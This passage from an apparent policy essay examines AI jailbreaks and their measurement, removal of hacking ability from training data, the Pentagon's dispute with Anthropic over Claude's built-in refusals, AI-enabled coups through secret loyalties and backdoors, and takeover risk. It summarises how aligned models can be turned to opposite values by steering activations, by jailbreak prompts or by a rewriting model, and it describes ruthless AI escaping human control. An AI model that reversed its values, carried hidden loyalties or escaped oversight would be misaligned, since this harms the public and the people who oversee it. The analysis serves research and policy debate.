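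Amazon's technique would probably score badly on discoverability, since it relied on an ordinary request. But if eight other models can do what Fable 5 did, J is no greater than A and the level is 0. That result would conveniently clear Anthropic's own product on a scale the company drafted after the event. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a rival test that also rates a jailbreak as less severe when it unlocks abilities that are already available. Unlike Anthropic's scale, the CNAS test also considers whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or keeps working while the model acts as an agent over a long task. That seems worth measuring separately after the espionage campaign run through Claude.

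The government could fairly object that J is hard to estimate from one report. Amazon's researchers tested the technique on known flaws and on flaws they had planted. Such tests can show that the safeguards failed, but they are weak evidence of what the jailbroken model might have found in code with unknown flaws. Anthropic is right that the report exposed no ability unique to Mythos. But a technique that got past the safeguards on easy material might also have worked on harder material, and officials had to decide before anyone had finished checking.

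Because the scale measures severity against A, whenever a rival releases a more dangerous model, A rises and every jailbreak of Fable 5 counts as less severe, even though the world is no safer. Each company could truthfully report that its own jailbreaks add nothing to the danger from the others' models. The scale is useful for deciding whether to recall one product, but it would be a misleading measure of the danger all the products create together.

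### How long do jailbreaks take to find?

The best figures on whether jailbreaks are getting harder come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), where Xander Davies leads the red team, which attacks models to test them. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak a model rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. This matches the 40-fold difference in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

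The improvement was uneven. Davies found that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Differences in general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains to companies' engineering effort on safeguards.

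Capability and robustness were only weakly related, which fits poorly with Pope's claim that AIs become more robust as they grow. If growth itself brought robustness, the most capable models should also have been the hardest to break. The figures fit better with Scott Alexander's comparison to ordinary software, which is about as secure as its makers pay for it to be.

In 2026 the trend stopped being a steady climb.

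| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic's latest defences | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | AISI found a universal jailbreak within six hours |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents within days |

These results come from CNAS, which took the last one from Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5. Anthropic still said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the model. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak covered too few kinds of request to count as universal, but "universal" has no settled definition. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that agreeing on a definition is part of the work on the severity scale. Fable 5's safeguards held when FAR.AI attacked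 the model in July, after the relaunch.

Hours are also an unreliable measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way of producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an expert can now make more attempts in an hour than in 2025. A model that takes six hours to jailbreak with this method might have taken much longer without it. And a jailbreak that takes AISI's specialists six hours could take an inexperienced criminal months.

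Developers can make jailbreaks difficult, and some have. But a new method can suddenly make them easier. A company that relied on last year's measurements of p(E) might not learn that they were out of date until an attack succeeded.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

If neither refusals nor filters hold reliably, a developer can try to make a model that is worse at the dangerous task. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. A classifier would offer little protection, because users who run the model on their own computers can leave the classifier out. Moonshot also cannot recall the model the way Anthropic recalled Fable 5.

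Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
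| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, it would have overtaken DeepSeek's model. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, which is similar to Anthropic's reasoning about capability gain.

The effect looks much smaller when measured against the previous model. The score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points without the cuts, which removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Either the filtering missed a lot of relevant material, or most of the skill came from training on other things, presumably programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it also started with whatever K3 already knew. K3's refusals had offered little protection. NIST, the US standards agency, reported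 that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in tests by CAISI and AISI.

Shortfalls like these are no surprise to Siddiqui and colleagues. They propose enforcing "capability control", their separate goal of fixed limits on ability, in three layers, each with a characteristic weakness:

- Filtering the training data works only if the developer finds nearly everything that teaches the ability.
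- Changing the weights may suppress an ability that further training can bring back.
- Filters around the finished model make mistakes, and anyone who has the weights can remove them.

Siddiqui and colleagues therefore want all three layers, with the emphasis depending on the product. For open weights they consider the training data the most robust defence, which was Moonshot's choice. Data filtering can't stop a model from working out something harmful by combining harmless facts, and filters around the model are better suited to that danger. The jump from 33.3% to 81% may be an example.

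They answer two objections. The first is that a fully aligned model would need no separate limits, because it would decline to use its dangerous abilities. They reply that false contexts can still mislead an aligned model, so it needs a backstop. The second is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to remove one part cleanly. They accept that perfect removal may be impossible but argue that making an ability harder to access is worthwhile, since most attackers have limited resources. AISI's figures support the second reply, at least for filters.

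The Fable 5 episode exposes a harder problem for the proposal. Siddiqui and colleagues use the example of detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, which a model should withhold from everyone. Few people have an honest need for it, so a fixed limit does little harm. Repairing code has no such natural limit. The boundary Anthropic ended up with applies whatever story a user tells, as Siddiqui and colleagues want, but it still depends on context, because it is based on what other models can find. Anthropic will have to move it whenever those models improve.

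They acknowledge that many abilities have both good and bad uses, and they suspect that limits on ability make trained models less useful more than alignment itself does. If that is right, a developer could preserve more of a model's usefulness by limiting fewer things. Anthropic's next step was consistent with this. It kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and that model hands requests over to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does.

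When a limit on a model's abilities works, it applies no matter who is directing the model. A model that can't write an exploit can't write one for a spy, for the author of a web page it has mistaken for its user, or for itself after a long run of bad reasoning. The limit also blocks legitimate users, such as a hospital's security team.

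## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: who should control an obedient AI?

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military work but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected both. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and on 25 September a US appeals court upheld a designation, partly because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that make it refuse some requests.

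If Pope and Belrose are right that AI does what people direct it to do, somebody has to decide which people should direct it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises that question, although it didn't involve a jailbreak. The government treated the developer's control over its own model as a threat.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

The fullest account of the negotiations is in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Northern District of California's August ruling in Anthropic's favour. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users already included the two prohibitions.

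Dario Amodei gave the Pentagon several reasons for keeping Anthropic's restrictions on Claude. He did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He thought AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Some of these are doubts about obedience, because a weapon that picks the wrong target, like a model that collects too much information, isn't doing what its user wants.

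On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the "all lawful uses" clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

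The government's case does not depend on that rhetoric. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know that a tool will work, and voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could buy something else if Claude didn't suit it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

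### Control before delivery and after it

The two courts that heard the dispute looked at different kinds of control. In California, Judge Rita Lin asked what Anthropic could do to Claude once the military had it. A Pentagon memo had warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden backdoors. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or see what the Pentagon types into it. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it did not trust the company. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism.

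In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to what Anthropic does before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority that the company encodes restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority took the power of training as seriously as Pope does, but saw it as a risk to the customer.

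The incidents look less alarming in the California ruling. It says that in one, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Still, a military planner may reasonably worry about future refusals. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

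The courts were also applying different laws. The law applied in California concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law applied in Washington covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson seems right about how far the reading extends, since every leading developer trains its models to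 refuse some requests.

Both rulings can stand for now because they rest on different laws. The government has relied on this, arguing that the two designations are separate actions, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports. But on free speech, the judges interpreted the same events differently. Lin saw retaliation, while the majority, in the passage quoted by Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term.

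Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported Anthropic's attempt to overturn the other, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed that case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026), but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour.

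### Who gains from loyal machines?

Pope worried about this kind of power in 2023. Pope argued that even the richest people and governments still depend on other humans, who are about as intelligent as they are and can refuse. Easily controlled AI would let them turn money directly into "extremely loyal intelligence". Because the most capable systems are expensive to build, a few large organisations would have most of this intelligence. Pope thought that societies probably do not recover from centralisation beyond a certain point.

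Pope's example was a government that uses AI to read everyone's messages and decide whom to imprison. If checking one person's messages took ten minutes a day, watching 300 million people would take about six million full-time staff, some of whom would object or leak. An AI could do the reading cheaply. Pope thought GPT-4 was capable enough, and that the main obstacles were intercepting the messages and supplying computing power. This is close to Amodei's point about surveillance law. A promise to stay within the law protects people less if the law was written on the assumption that nobody can read everything. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that Congress, rather than a contractor, should fix the law.

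The example of an AI censor fits poorly with Pope's argument about jailbreaks. The censor would constantly process text from people with strong reasons to mislead it. If a model follows whoever addressed it most recently, a dissident could redirect the censor by writing the right message. The state would need a model that resists such text, and developers are working hard on that resistance for good reasons, such as protecting users' files from hostile web pages. Centralised power therefore depends on AI that only its owner can control, which is more dangerous than Pope's ping-pong match between developers and users.

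*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, studies the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize a state. It identifies three sources of danger:

- AI workers that are loyal to a single leader and replace officials and soldiers who might have refused
- secret loyalties, which somebody builds into a system so that it appears to serve everyone but will side with them
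- exclusive access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design or strategic planning

The first danger is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 helpers, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them does is

0.99^1000

or about 1 in 23,000. If AI replaced all but 50 of the helpers, the chance would be 0.99^50, or about 60%. The percentages are invented, but replacing people with AI removes a protection that additional copies of the AI would not restore. A thousand copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply, and a jailbreak that worked on one would probably work on the rest.

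Pope and Davidson and colleagues share the worry but want somewhat different remedies. Pope suggests forbidding governments to use AI for mass censorship, and preventing lasting gaps between the AI available to security services and the AI available to the public. Davidson and colleagues also want limits on governments. In addition, they want models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, which means deliberately making the models less controllable by the people in charge of them.

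The analysis by Davidson and colleagues does not strongly support either side in the Pentagon dispute. A head of state could misuse an army of obedient machines, which is a reason to want some refusals that no official can switch off. But the head of an AI company could also plot a coup, and is well placed to build a secret loyalty into the AI. Davidson and colleagues take seriously the danger of backdoors described in the Pentagon's memo, although Lin found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could have exploited one. They recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company's hidden loyalties or published rules could determine what an army does.

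### Better refusals move power to the developer

When a user and the developer disagree about a request, the user's chance of getting the answer, p(E), and the developer's control add up to one. Any training that makes the model harder for users to redirect therefore gives the developer more control over that request.

Most people will welcome that if the user is a fraudster. But if an officer rewords a lawful request until Claude stops refusing it, the officer has also jailbroken Claude by the definition used here. Anthropic would record a failed safeguard, while the Pentagon might say that the tool had finally worked. In June, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because researchers had got round its safeguards. The government could hold both positions without contradiction, since it wants officials, but not strangers, to be able to override the developer.

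A developer can partly meet that wish by giving different users different models. The Pentagon's version, Claude Gov, came with a looser usage policy than the commercial Claude, and its monitoring could not block anything. But somebody must decide who gets the looser version. Pope considered a government panel that would approve each new use of AI, and warned that a panel with enough discretion would have "de-facto veto power", so factions would fight to control it. Hegseth made nearly the same complaint about Anthropic. Pope proposed letting the panel refuse only on narrow safety grounds that others could measure. Anthropic's argument about unreliable weapons might pass that test if the company published the results, but its argument about surveillance and democratic values probably would not, however good it is.

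### The alignment paradox

Robust refusals might have another drawback. In *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2025), Robert West and Roland Aydin argue that the better developers align a model with human values, the easier they may make it for someone else to give it the opposite values. Teaching a model to prefer good behaviour also teaches it to distinguish good from bad, and the sharper that distinction is, the less an adversary has to do to reverse the preference.

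West and Aydin describe three ways this could happen. Someone with access to the network can push its internal activity in the opposite direction. A user can do something similar with a jailbreak prompt. An adversary can also, without changing the model, train a second one to rewrite its answers so that they express the opposite values.

Some of the evidence fits the claim that alignment makes models easier to turn toward bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues found that training on human feedback separated good and bad behaviour more sharply, which in their theorem shortens the prompt an attacker needs. The best-aligned models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study also deteriorated most, though they had the most room to get worse. Two other results would be unlikely if alignment simply had this effect. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a later model took much longer to jailbreak than an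 earlier one, and Chua and colleagues made jailbreaks less successful by tying refusal more closely to the recognition of harm.

The paradox therefore seems more serious when people can alter a model or its output than when they can only type into it. The people who can alter it include its owner and anyone who steals the weights. A would-be dictator who took over a carefully aligned system might have little trouble turning it against the values it was trained to follow.

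### What the argument changes about risk and policy

Pope and Belrose's estimate of a 1% risk of extinction does not cover these dangers. Belrose told Byrnes that the figure leaves out misuse. A fuller estimate would be

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned AI takes over) + P(people cause one with AI that they control)

where each catastrophe counts only once. Reclassifying jailbreaks as misuse moves some evidence from the first term to the second. It gives no reason to think that the total is smaller.

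The commenter Noosphere89 argued that if AI is easy to control, most proposals to pause its development become unjustifiable, "at least without extra assumptions". In that case, the commenter said, governments should worry more about bioterrorism and less about AI rebelling, and "know your customer" laws, which make companies verify their buyers' identities, become much more important.

The case for checking customers is strong. Anthropic stopped the 2025 espionage campaign by banning accounts, and checks might have made new accounts harder to open. Checks would not help with models that people download and run themselves, or when a web page hijacks an honest customer's assistant. They also would not help in the Pentagon dispute, because Anthropic knew who the customer was.

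The case against pauses is weaker. If jailbreaks are misuse, people who want a pause lose one piece of evidence, but many of them never relied on it, and they could still want time to prepare defences against misuse. Pope even thought that a pause would probably reduce centralisation if it affected all the leading companies equally, because others could catch up, though it would probably increase centralisation if it affected only half of them.

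Byrnes objects to the optimism more broadly. Even if controlling AI has an easy technical solution, he expects that some people won't use it. Some will build an AI that relentlessly pursues a result they want, because that looks like the best way to get it. Others will do it out of curiosity, because they believe AI deserves its own goals, or because they trust a safeguard that doesn't work. If the AI is capable enough and its goal outweighs its habit of obedience, it will escape human control. Byrnes expects well-supervised AIs and ruthless ones to exist side by side, and he leans towards thinking that humanity would not survive. He is very uncertain, since the outcome depends on regulation and on whether attack or defence has the advantage, but he considers 1% far too low.

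Noosphere89 replied that developers have a motive to keep their systems under control, because an AI that nobody can control would lose them money. That argument probably applies to a company with a product to protect, but it applies less well to researchers who don't believe in the danger. Byrnes pointed out that checks on customers would miss these researchers too, because they build the systems rather than buy them.

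Byrnes also asked Pope and Belrose to commit in advance to disowning their essay if powerful AI turns out to work differently from today's language models. Several conclusions people draw from the argument depend on powerful AI working like those models.

| Conclusion | Does it follow if jailbreaks are misuse? | Must future systems resemble today's? |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak alone doesn't show that an AI has its own aims | Yes | No |
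| Companies should check their customers | Yes, for models they host | No |
| AI will concentrate power | Only if owners can stop others redirecting it | Yes |
| The risk of a misaligned takeover is about 1% | No, it needs other evidence | Yes |
| Pauses lose their justification | No, they lose one argument | Yes |

Byrnes's main example of a different system is one that keeps learning while people use it, as a brain does. Developers can reset a language model and repeat a test on the same network. A system that keeps learning might change after reading a newspaper, which would put every earlier test in doubt. Lin's ruling relied partly on Claude not learning in this way. A deployed Claude model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. If the military buys an AI that keeps learning, a good test result before delivery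 will be weaker evidence of whom it will obey a month later.
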